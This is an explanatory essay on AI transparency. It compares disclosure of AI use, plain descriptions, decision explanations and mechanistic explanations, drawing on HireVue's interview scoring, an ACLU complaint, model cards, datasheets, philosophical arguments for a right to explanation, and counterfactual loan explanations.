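# What the public wants from AI transparency: disclosure of use or explanation of the mechanism

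## Kinds of information about an AI system and who uses them

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making information about an AI system available to the people who use it, oversee it or live with its decisions. An organisation can tell people that it uses an AI system and what for, give a person the reasons for a decision about her, or try to explain the computation inside the model, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. Advocates of transparency disagree about which of these should come first, and the disagreement is harder to settle because it mixes three questions: what information people want, what information changes their trust, and what information organisations owe them. Surveys can help answer the first question and experiments the second, but a poll cannot settle the third, which is a matter for argument about rights and duties.

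### One hiring tool, four kinds of information

HireVue, an American company, sells employers software that scores recorded job interviews. The candidate answers questions alone on camera, and a model rates the answers. HireVue is the developer (it builds the system), the employer is the deployer (it uses the system), and the candidate is the decision subject. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) is the company's own account, so it is poor evidence that the tool works well, but it is detailed enough to show how four kinds of information differ.

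Use disclosure means telling people that an organisation uses an AI system, for what purpose, on what data and within what limits. For the interview tool, the disclosure would read roughly as follows. The employer uses HireVue's software to score recorded answers so it can screen many candidates quickly and cheaply. The software uses only the candidate's words and flags an answer for human review when it picks up too little speech to score. The employer makes the hiring decision. HireVue shows candidates a consent form that covers much of this. Those who decline AI scoring answer the same questions, and recruiters rate their answers by hand.

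A plain description is a non-technical account of what a system does, when an organisation uses it and what happens to its result. In HireVue's system, a transcription service turns speech into text, a language model turns the text into numbers, and a scoring model turns the numbers into a rating for one competency, such as adaptability, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The system does not use facial expression or tone of voice. HireVue trained the scoring model on ratings from about 60 people, with two or three scoring each answer.

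Employers decide how to use the rating. An older edition of HireVue's *Explainability Statement* (2026), posted in January 2026 but with a 2022 copyright date, includes a sample chart. In it, recruiters advance candidates who score 67% or more, watch the middle group's interviews before deciding, and watch the lowest group's only if they are short of candidates. A candidate can understand this without knowing anything about machine learning, and for someone in the lowest group it may be the most important fact about the system, because it means that perhaps nobody will watch her interview.

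A decision explanation gives the reasons why a particular person received a particular outcome. A rejected candidate might be told that her answer on adaptability reached the second of five levels, that she claimed to cope well with change but gave no example, and that the employer took only people from the top group. HireVue can produce a feedback report for each candidate, though the employer can switch it off. In HireVue's view, explaining a score essentially means describing the competency and the level the candidate reached. That description mostly restates the score in words. It omits what in the answer produced the score, where the employer drew the line, and what else the employer weighed. HireVue holds that candidates who want to challenge a decision must go to the employer, because the employer makes it.

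A mechanistic explanation is an account of the computations inside a model that produce its output. HireVue's language model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers. A mechanistic explanation would have to show how the model turns words into those numbers, what the numbers (or combinations of them) stand for, and how the scoring model weighs them. The company publishes the length of this list and the result of a study of 99,411 rated responses, in which the tool's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with expert ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation measures how closely the tool's scores track the experts' ratings but does not explain how the tool produces those scores. The company does not explain what any of the 768 numbers stands for.

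Researchers do have such accounts for much smaller pieces of behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that continues the sequence ABABA with B. Some of the model's components find an earlier A, and others retrieve the letter that came after it.

### Explaining outputs and explaining computation

To find out what drives a score, HireVue's staff delete a sentence or phrase from an answer, run the model again and note how the score changes. Phrases such as "handle change very easily" weigh heavily in the adaptability score. This test is an example of explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods that explain a model's outputs, often without describing its actual computation. Interpretability research tries to make the model's internal workings understandable. The deletion test compares only inputs and outputs, so it is not mechanistic under the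 narrow technical definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe set out, which requires tracing causes through the model's intermediate stages. They recount that the researcher Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits inside a network from methods that highlight the pixels an image model responds to.

The border is not sharp, and *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that the literature uses "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide interpretability research into three threads: building models simple enough to understand, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and explaining how a model solves a whole class of problems. They reserve "mechanistic" for the third, while much of XAI concerns single decisions.

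The difference matters because an explanation can match what a model does on some inputs and still misdescribe how the model does it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of such "just-so stories". HireVue's deletion test is at least a real experiment on the model, but a candidate who learns that one sentence raised her score still does not know why, or whether it would have done so in another answer.

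### How the kinds come apart

A company can fully disclose a system without understanding how it works. Sharkey and colleagues observe that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms the model learns. HireVue could print every fact about purpose, data and use on its consent form, and its engineers still would not know what the 768 numbers mean.

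A developer may also fully understand a rule and keep it from the people assessed with it. HireVue's earlier model included a tally of the words in an answer, and its engineers could see the weight of each word. The word "team" raised the teamwork score. If "aggressive" raised a score and men used it more than women, the engineers could reduce its weight. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, objected in its complaint, *In re HireVue*, that HireVue gave candidates neither their scores nor the factors and logic behind them. At the time of the complaint, HireVue also scored facial expressions, a practice it had dropped by early 2021 (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*).

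A person can receive feedback without knowing whether software assessed her. *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) against HireVue and the software company Intuit, concerns D.K., a Deaf Indigenous woman who sought a promotion at Intuit in 2024. As quoted in the complaint, the email inviting her to a HireVue interview mentioned timed video, essay and multiple-choice questions but not AI. After rejecting her, Intuit sent feedback that advised her to "practice active listening". She inferred from the return address and the generic wording that HireVue's automated analysis had produced it. Intuit denies the allegations entirely, according to ASE's *When AI Discriminates Against Disabled Applicants*. If the complaint is accurate, D.K. received something close to a decision explanation but no use disclosure, so she had to guess whether software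 had assessed her.

Laws also require only some of these kinds of information. The Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, in force since January 2020, applies to employers who use AI to analyze applicants' video interviews. They must notify applicants beforehand, explain "how the artificial intelligence works" and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. This explanation can hardly be more than a plain description, since laypeople read it before an interview, although the quoted phrase might suggest an account of the mechanism. The provision does not give rejected applicants a right to reasons.

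### Who can do what with each kind

*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives four audiences for explanations from legal requirements: data science teams, the human operators of a system, the people it affects and the bodies that represent them, and the regulators, judges and auditors who review it afterwards. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) adds society at large, and the watchdogs and journalists who uncover information and explain it to others. The table uses the five groups that matter most to a question about the public.

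| Audience | Use disclosure | Plain description | Decision explanation | Mechanistic explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision subjects | Decline AI scoring or ask for another format | Notice that the tool may suit them badly | Correct an error, contest the outcome, do better next time | Little without an expert's help |
| General public | Object to a use or support it | Judge whether the use makes sense | Little, unless cases become public | Little directly; rely on experts |
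| Journalists and researchers | Find systems worth investigating | Work out what to test | Compare cases and look for unequal treatment | Check a developer's claims, given access to the model |
| Regulators and courts | Learn which rules apply and whom to question | Compare the stated purpose with the actual use | Decide whether one outcome was lawful | Verify claims about safety, so far as methods allow |
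| Developers | Learn where deployers have put the model | Instruct deployers and their staff | Trace single errors | Find and repair the cause of a fault |

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) summarises the literature as showing that people affected by an AI system want explanations so they can seek recourse or contest the result, while developers want them for debugging. But an explanation of a decision comes too late for some purposes, such as asking for an accommodation in advance. D.K. already knew HireVue's platform from her work at Intuit, and she asked beforehand for captions typed by a human. An outside applicant who received the same email would have known less. A plain description of the system would have alerted her that the process might begin with automatic transcription. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got, on average, every other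 word of deaf and hard of hearing speakers wrong. A perfect account of the 768 numbers would not have helped her, because any transcription error would have occurred before the language model received the text.

In practice, the people who build AI systems have been the main users of explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews with organisations and found that explanations of single outputs were used mainly by engineers and data scientists, to audit models before release. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky found the same priorities in 2023 among 59 builders, who focused more on accuracy and debugging than on helping affected people understand decisions. The sample was small and drawn from people who already worked on transparency, so builders in general may well care less about helping affected people understand.

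Mechanistic explanations have the fewest direct readers. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that most methods require a deep understanding of model internals and direct access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that developers of the most powerful systems often keep private. They match end users with a high-level rationale in human terms, and policymakers and auditors with summaries of the whole system. They also treat faithfulness to the model and understandability as separate properties, so an explanation can be accurate and still useless to its reader. The public therefore benefits from interpretability research indirectly, through experts it has to trust to read the explanations.

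A single document will not serve everyone. Regulators and auditors need rigorous, formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that this can conflict with the simplicity end users look for.

### Accountability and legitimacy

People often ask for transparency as a route to accountability. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or customer. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why, the forum can question and judge that account, and the judgement may bring consequences for the actor. Accountability therefore requires information, questioning and consequences, and publishing a document provides at most the information. D.K.'s case involves all three. According to the ACLU, she asked Intuit for her personnel file and got only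 minimal documents, which limited both her information and the questions she could ask. Any consequences were up to the Colorado Civil Rights Division, from which the complaint seeks relief.

Justifying conduct also takes more than describing a model. König and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, distinguish knowing an algorithm's decision model from knowing why its makers chose that model and which values guided them. Even with a complete mechanistic explanation of HireVue's scores, an employer would still have to explain why it thinks recorded answers are a good test of a tax manager. König and colleagues add that laypeople usually lack the expertise to assess an algorithm's design, so society will often have to delegate the task to expert auditors.

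An authority is legitimate if it exercises its power rightfully. The same study distinguishes three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the say that affected people had in a decision, throughput legitimacy from how the process runs, and output legitimacy from how good the results are. For the hiring tool, these depend on whether HireVue consulted candidates or groups that represent them, whether applicants get notice and a way to object, and whether the scores identify people who do the job well. Transparency is part of throughput legitimacy. It may help people judge the results, but it doesn't determine how well the tool chooses.

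An authority has perceived legitimacy when people accept its use of power, and justified legitimacy when they have good reason to accept it. HireVue cites feedback from 1.5 million candidates, 80% of whom enjoyed the experience. Even at face value, that is evidence about perception and has no bearing on whether the software transcribes every speaker correctly. König and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that public accountability needs rules to protect it "regardless of what citizens think". Surveys and experiments measure perceived legitimacy. They can inform an argument about justified legitimacy, for instance by showing what people fail to notice, but they cannot replace that argument.

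A survey that asks only about "transparency" can't show which kind of information people want. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky treat explainability as one subset of transparency, alongside a system's purpose, the origin of its data, the metrics it optimises and who is responsible for it. Suppose two people agree that hiring software should be transparent, but one wants to be told in the invitation email that software will score her interview, while the other wants independent experts to examine the model's internals. Both would give the same answer, and no later analysis could tell them apart. Researchers therefore have to describe each kind of information separately and, ideally, make respondents choose between them.

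## The case for disclosing use, purpose and data first

Official guidelines are as unclear about what "transparency" means as a vague survey question. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. The guidelines differed widely on what organisations should disclose. Some called for notice that an organisation uses AI, others for source code, the use of data, the system's limitations or who is responsible for it.

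Some people argue that organisations should begin by disclosing that they use a system, what they use it for and on what data. "First" can mean earliest, because a person needs this information before she can do anything with the rest. It can also mean most important, so that a regulator who could require only one kind of information should require this one. The claim about order is hard to dispute, but the claim about importance needs more argument and draws most of the objections.

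### Notice before contest

An applicant who doesn't know that software scored her interview cannot ask what it measured, whether it transcribed her correctly or who chose it. D.K., the applicant at Intuit, could raise such questions only because she guessed that software was involved.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) breaks a challenge to an automated decision into stages, each dependent on the one before. The person must learn the reason for the decision, get evidence to check it, find a body that will hear her case, have that body judge it by clear standards, and obtain a remedy if she wins. Notice comes before all of these, because people don't ask for the reasons behind an algorithm's decision if they don't know an algorithm was used.

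Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the resolved cases, challengers who got no evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11, and those who got at least some succeeded in 101 of 109. In 58 of the 109, challengers had only the system's outputs or patterns in aggregate data, without its inputs or logic, and they succeeded in 56. In one of these cases, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after output data showed that its hiring algorithm filtered out applicants over 55.

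These figures suggest that people can win without seeing a mechanism, but they are weak evidence that access causes success. Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The coding probably widens the gap. A borderline case counted as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for plaintiffs with strong cases. The winners also had evidence about outcomes, which is more than a notice provides. Court records can't show how often a lack of notice matters, because people who never learn that an algorithm judged them don't sue over it.

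### The choice to use a system

Employers, lenders and public agencies decide whether to use an AI system and for what purpose. Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that critics who call a system inscrutable make a category error by ascribing values to the machinery instead of to the people who designed, built and deployed it. Whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for some purpose, and outsiders can demand the reasons for that judgement and test them, whether or not anyone can trace the computation.

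Kroll gives the example of a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers because good clothes go with higher incomes. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and Kroll thinks the lender should reject the model before using it. To object, a borrower would need to know what the model is for and that it uses clothing, but not how it weighs clothing.

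*Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that explaining a single decision doesn't address whether the criteria behind it are justified. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have got her the loan has to take for granted that lenders should judge people by income. The paper proposes that organisations publish the algorithm's goal, how its designers made that goal measurable, how the algorithm performed in tests, and proof that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone.

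They imagine a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the gates to prevent terrorist attacks. The goal is easy to state, but measuring it involves choices that people can dispute. The vendor might treat admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad, and train the system to make as few mistakes as possible. It might also define fairness as equal error rates across races and genders. A security expert could reply that missing a terrorist is far worse, and a campaign group could object to racial bias in the database of suspects. Nobody in this argument has to know how the network compares two faces. Fans could follow most of it if the vendor used plain words, though they would need some statistics to judge the error rates.

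A stated purpose also helps identify who must answer for it. Loi and colleagues hold that the designers and the deployer should have the same goal, and that a mismatch is a problem for accountability. HireVue tells candidates to take challenges to the employer, so a notice that named both companies and identified which one set the pass mark would keep candidates from complaining to the wrong one.

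The legal scholars Gillis and Simons make a similar point about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. In *Explanation < Justification*, they argue that the long debate over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation is misguided. They hold that institutions owe a justification, and that the form of any explanation should depend on who must justify what to whom. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, an essay from the research institute Data & Society, goes further and rejects algorithmic transparency as a "false hope" that obscures the politics at stake. There is a hint of those politics in the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, where proposals for technical routes to transparency came mostly from companies, while data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits.

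### Seeing inside a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that people who can see inside a system may not understand it, and that those who understand it may not be able to control it. People who call for opening the "black box" often assume that access will bring both. Engineers with complete access to image recognition systems could not say precisely why the systems failed on dark-skinned faces. Even the full source code, training data and test data would show a system only at one moment, and many systems keep changing. Knowing how a system works may also give people no power to change it. Critics have long called for transparency from data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information, but the industry has so far been more powerful than its critics.

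Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to look across a system instead of inside it, at the institutions, staff, data and rules that the software connects. In the hiring case, this would include the transcription service, the consent form and the recruiter who watches the lowest group's interviews only when short of candidates. None of this is in the model, and much of it belongs in a use disclosure or a plain description.

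Those who favor disclosing use, purpose and data first also stress timing. The US National Environmental Policy Act gives the public a say while officials are still forming a proposal, and something similar is possible for AI that governments buy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes new forms of accountability that begin before deployment, and proposes that governments use contracts and procurement to extend public values to private vendors. People who learn about a system at that stage can oppose the system itself, not just one of its results.

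However, most of the ten limits of transparency that Ananny and Crawford list apply as much to a notice as to source code. An organisation can disclose a bad practice and continue it, or release so many records that nobody finds the important one. Their argument weakens the case for starting with the model's internals, but it does not show that disclosing use and purpose would be enough.

### Training data and personal data

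People may care less about how a system works than about what it does with their information. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) start from the user and argue that anything an organisation tells users should be understandable, honest and relevant to their own dealings with the system.

Mei and colleagues distinguish the data that developers train a system on from the data it takes in while people use it. Training data matters because a system's behaviour follows from it, including any tendency to fail particular groups. Users rarely read about training data, but a company that buys a model needs the information to describe the product honestly. The handling of personal data concerns users directly. Mei and colleagues favour a standard checklist of plain-language questions, such as whether data leaks to unintended recipients and what would happen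 if it did. A job applicant can ask these questions about her recorded interview without knowing anything about machine learning. They add that users also need to know the overall goals of the company or platform behind the system.

Mei and colleagues support disclosure because a company can already tell users much of what they need to know. They also value explanations that show users how their own inputs caused an output, and they do not rank data above explanation.

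### Model cards and datasheets

Developers already have standard forms for much of this information. One is the model card, a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes nine sections for the card and includes a completed example for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Entry for the smile detector |
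|---|---|
| Model details | Built by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto in 2018; a neural network, version 1 |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people, finding smiling photos; not suitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Tested by gender and age group; race, skin type, camera and lighting may also matter |
| Metrics | Four error rates, such as the share of "smiling" labels that are wrong |
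| Evaluation data | One part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | No results by race or skin type; gender recorded only as male or female |

The tests showed that the model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups.

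A datasheet does the same job for a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions cover the life of a dataset: why its creators made it and who funded it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what others should and should not use it for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. If the data concerns people, the creators must say whether they notified those people and obtained their consent, what exact wording they used, and whether people can later withdraw consent. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

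A stated purpose gives an auditor something to test against. Suppose a school bought the smile detector to find out whether its pupils were happy. An auditor could show the misuse by comparing the school's announcement with the card, and could check the published error rates by rerunning the model on the same public photographs. Without a stated purpose, she could still count errors but could not say which matter most. Mitchell and colleagues observe that people who run a surveillance system may care most about the people it misses, while those under surveillance care about false alarms. Software engineers routinely test programs against a specification. The law article *Accountable Algorithms*, excerpted by The Living Library, extends this practice to public decisions, where organisations can declare a system's purpose before they use it and verify afterwards that they kept to it.

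Developers have adopted both forms. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, uses model cards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. The main readers are professionals. In an analysis of 32,000 cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model, which is useful to people choosing a model but hardly matters to someone a model has rejected. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use cards to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better. A job candidate would still need the employer to explain the card in plain language.

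### False statements, burdens and unknown behaviour

Organisations write their own disclosures and can leave out or misstate whatever embarrasses them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's reliability depends on its makers' integrity, and Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Organisations can also leave things out without lying. When Gebru and colleagues tried their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical ones. The researchers therefore scattered these among the others and, on lawyers' advice, dropped questions that asked directly about compliance with regulations. The builders whom Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky studied reported little motivation to be transparent, and Mei and colleagues point out that a company that profits from selling user data has a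 reason to promise privacy and break the promise.

Defenders of disclosure can answer that a false statement at least gives others something to disprove, which silence does not. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend outside audits and adversarial testing alongside model cards. An auditor with access to a model can remeasure its error rates, but she cannot learn from testing whether the people in the training data gave consent. For that she needs the developer's records and the legal power to demand them.

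Disclosure can also shift work from organisations to individuals. Ananny and Crawford object that transparency leaves each person to find and interpret the information, like a shopper in a market with perfect information. Privacy notices are a discouraging precedent. Mei and colleagues describe users who accept legal jargon because they have no alternative, and others who wrongly believe that the notice gives them control. A HireVue candidate can decline AI scoring, but she must decide without knowing whether declining improves her chances. Edwards and Veale (2018) ask in the subtitle of *Enslaving the Algorithm* whether a "right to better decisions" should replace the right to an explanation. The same question could apply to a right to notice.

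The best reply is to address most disclosures to people with the time and power to use them. Loi and colleagues write for society, or a regulator acting for it, rather than for the individual who has just been denied a loan. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. The reply is sound, but it makes the position more expensive, because somebody has to pay that audience and give it access. Individuals also still need notice, because no auditor could have asked Intuit for captions on D.K.'s behalf.

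The hardest objection to answer is that developers cannot disclose behaviour they don't know about. Gebru and colleagues accept that the creators of a dataset cannot foresee every use, and that they often lack the demographic labels they would need to find a bias. If a lender gave Kroll's credit model photographs of applicants, an honest statement that the model uses photographs would not reveal that it had learned to take their clothes into account. Mei and colleagues conclude that an honest account of a model's limits may first require techniques for explaining how it works, which is a problem for the view that disclosure should come first.

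Kroll answers that careful validation and experiment do far more than mechanistic explanation to make software understandable, and that deploying inadequate technology is malpractice. Mitchell and colleagues' second example supports him. Their card for a model that scores the toxicity of online comments reports tests in which researchers swapped identity terms into template sentences. The first version performed badly on terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already noticed, and a later version did better. The tests exposed the fault without anyone examining the network's internals. But the testers had to think of those terms, and a developer can disclose only the gaps it knows about, as the smile detector's card does for race.

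## The case for giving people reasons for decisions about them

Tests like those on the toxicity model can show how often a system goes wrong and for which groups. But a woman who has been refused a loan wants to know why the bank refused her and whether it made a mistake in her case. Some philosophers hold that the bank owes her an answer, regardless of what people say they want in surveys. People who see no use for an explanation today may badly need one when their own application fails.

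### A right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that scored teachers' performance. Some teachers lost their jobs because of their scores and could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught mathematics, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Vredenburgh (2022) uses cases like this to argue that people have a right to explanation.

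On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do, so it needs a justification. The right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. A burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. A right that passes this test would stand even if most people were happy to do without it.

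Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and getting mistakes corrected. This interest matters a great deal in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the credit system. A borrower who doesn't know a lender's rules can't prepare for them or show that the lender misapplied them.

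On her account, a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally produces the result that the rule rewards, such as repaying loans on time. Neither requires a trace of the computation in their own case.

One could object that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than they need reasons, since most challengers in Stewart's court cases who had only output data succeeded. Vredenburgh considers this objection using the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, all of which required personality tests, and got none of them. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and learning the result was enough for his father, a retired lawyer, to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position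 have no lawyer in the family. An applicant who learns that her credit score cost her a job probably doesn't know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful evidence of it.

The cost of explaining decisions is a harder problem. An explanation simple enough for anyone to follow may be too crude to be useful, while one tailored to each person would be expensive and would require the organisation to collect more data about them. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free help from experts in applying it, as welfare caseworkers do. She points to an Australian scheme that sent out welfare debt notices on the assumption that people earn their income evenly over the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with irregular work could show that their notices were wrong without needing individual explanations.

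Vredenburgh accepts that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate summaries. When such a system imposes harms or distributes entitlements and the stakes are high, she would forbid it if people had no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits such as jobs, she would allow more abstract explanations. A rejected job applicant may therefore have a weaker claim to personal reasons than a rejected borrower. US law roughly follows this distinction, requiring lenders to give reasons for every refusal but employers to justify their methods only when there is evidence of discrimination.

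The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation*, however, argues that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The kinds it examines include reasons for a specific bureaucratic decision.

### Reasons owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that organisations owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person affected. He is concerned with power that governs people, such as a welfare agency's or a large social media platform's. Good results alone do not justify such power. Whoever holds it must also use it properly and have the right to use it. People must be able to find out whether both are true, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement.

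Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random and authorises them to fine people for littering. The town keeps no record, so none of these residents can prove their authority. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you have no more reason to obey than if a stranger had asked. Lazar concludes that authority depends partly on people being able to verify it.

The explanation must therefore allow a reasonably competent citizen to check that officials are using their power properly. Lazar says she would need information including the rules the system applies, the data behind it, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the result. She would also need a record of who made each design choice and who authorised them to make it. He says explicitly that she does not need a detailed account of how the model works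 inside.

Much of Lazar's list overlaps with the disclosures in the previous section, and his argument gives the rejected individual less than it first seems to. The duty is to be able to explain when asked, often at the level of the whole system. He thinks the person affected will often have no valid complaint if the decision was correct on its merits, although the public still will. But he doesn't accept justification as a substitute for explanation. A good argument for an outcome doesn't show how officials reached it or whether they were entitled to decide, and people may need an explanation most when there is no good argument for the outcome.

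### Being heard

The psychologist Tom Tyler gave a different reason to explain decisions. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts, he argued that people judge authorities largely by how fairly they behave, not only by whether the result is favourable. In his theory of procedural justice, people want a chance to speak, a neutral decision-maker, respectful treatment and signs that the authority means well. Reasons can show a person that someone considered what she said and applied the same rules to her as to everyone else.

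Tyler's theory concerns perceived legitimacy, so on its own it would favour any explanation that satisfied people, even a polite but empty one. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, draws on the philosophers Meyerson and Mackenzie, who treat procedural justice as something authorities owe people. They hold that defendants must have the chance to present evidence even when the court would reach the right verdict without it. Applied to a loan decision, this view gives the applicant a claim to reasons, because she can hardly answer a case against her that she hasn't heard.

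### The smallest change that would have helped

These arguments support the view that organisations owe people reasons, but they don't establish what a usable reason looks like when a complex model made the decision. The best-known proposal is the counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he had earned £45,000.

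To find such a statement, software searches for an altered application that is as close as possible to the real one but gets a different result. Wachter and colleagues write the search as

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the real application, *x′* the altered one, *f* the model and *y′* the desired result. The first term penalises an altered application that misses the desired result, and *λ* sets how heavily. The second term, *d*, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. The software raises *λ* until the model's result is close enough to the desired one.

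*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model refuses her but would accept any of five altered versions of her application.

| Application | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Details changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
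| Real (refused) | €25,000 | Female | Temporary | 30 | | |
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| C | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

The distance calculation puts every detail on a scale from 0 to 1. Incomes in the table span €10,000, so the extra €1,000 in B counts as 0.1. Ages span five years, so one extra year counts as 0.2. A different type of job counts as 1. The distance is √(0.1² + 0.2² + 1²), or about 1.025.

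The bank could therefore tell her that she would have got the loan if she had had a permanent job, earned €1,000 more and been a year older. It could say this without describing how the model works inside. Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a small neural network that predicts law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam (LSAT) score. Even this network has 941 weights, which would be hard to explain to a student, but the method produced statements such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

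### Several true explanations

The sentence about the permanent job is true, but it leaves out the possible role of the applicant's gender. If the bank counts how many details change, A is the smallest change, and the bank would tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning €3,000 more. If the bank uses the distance, B comes first and the explanation doesn't mention her gender. Both measures are defensible, and a bank that has seen all five options can pick the measure that favours the option it prefers. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race or gender unchanged is no evidence that the model doesn't use that attribute.

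Even with full access to the procedure, an auditor can struggle to tell whether a bank deliberately selected an explanation or whether it differs for honest reasons. Hinns and colleagues found that honest differences between methods and settings often change the explanation more than deliberate selection does. They recommend standard procedures and reproducible results over trying to detect deliberate selection afterwards. A regulator could, for instance, require lenders to fix the distance measure before they see any applications.

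An accurate counterfactual explanation can also be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) gives the example of an applicant who could qualify for a loan by earning $5,000 more or by staying six more months in his job. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a raise, a smaller one may be enough, because he will also have been in the job longer. The lender doesn't know which option suits him and would have to ask more about his life to find out.

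US credit law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. A reason can be as brief as "length of residence", without saying that it was too short. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to tell an applicant what counted against her, while a counterfactual is meant to tell her how to succeed next time. A counterfactual could give someone who narrowly missed the threshold useful advice about her income without revealing that another factor had counted heavily against her.

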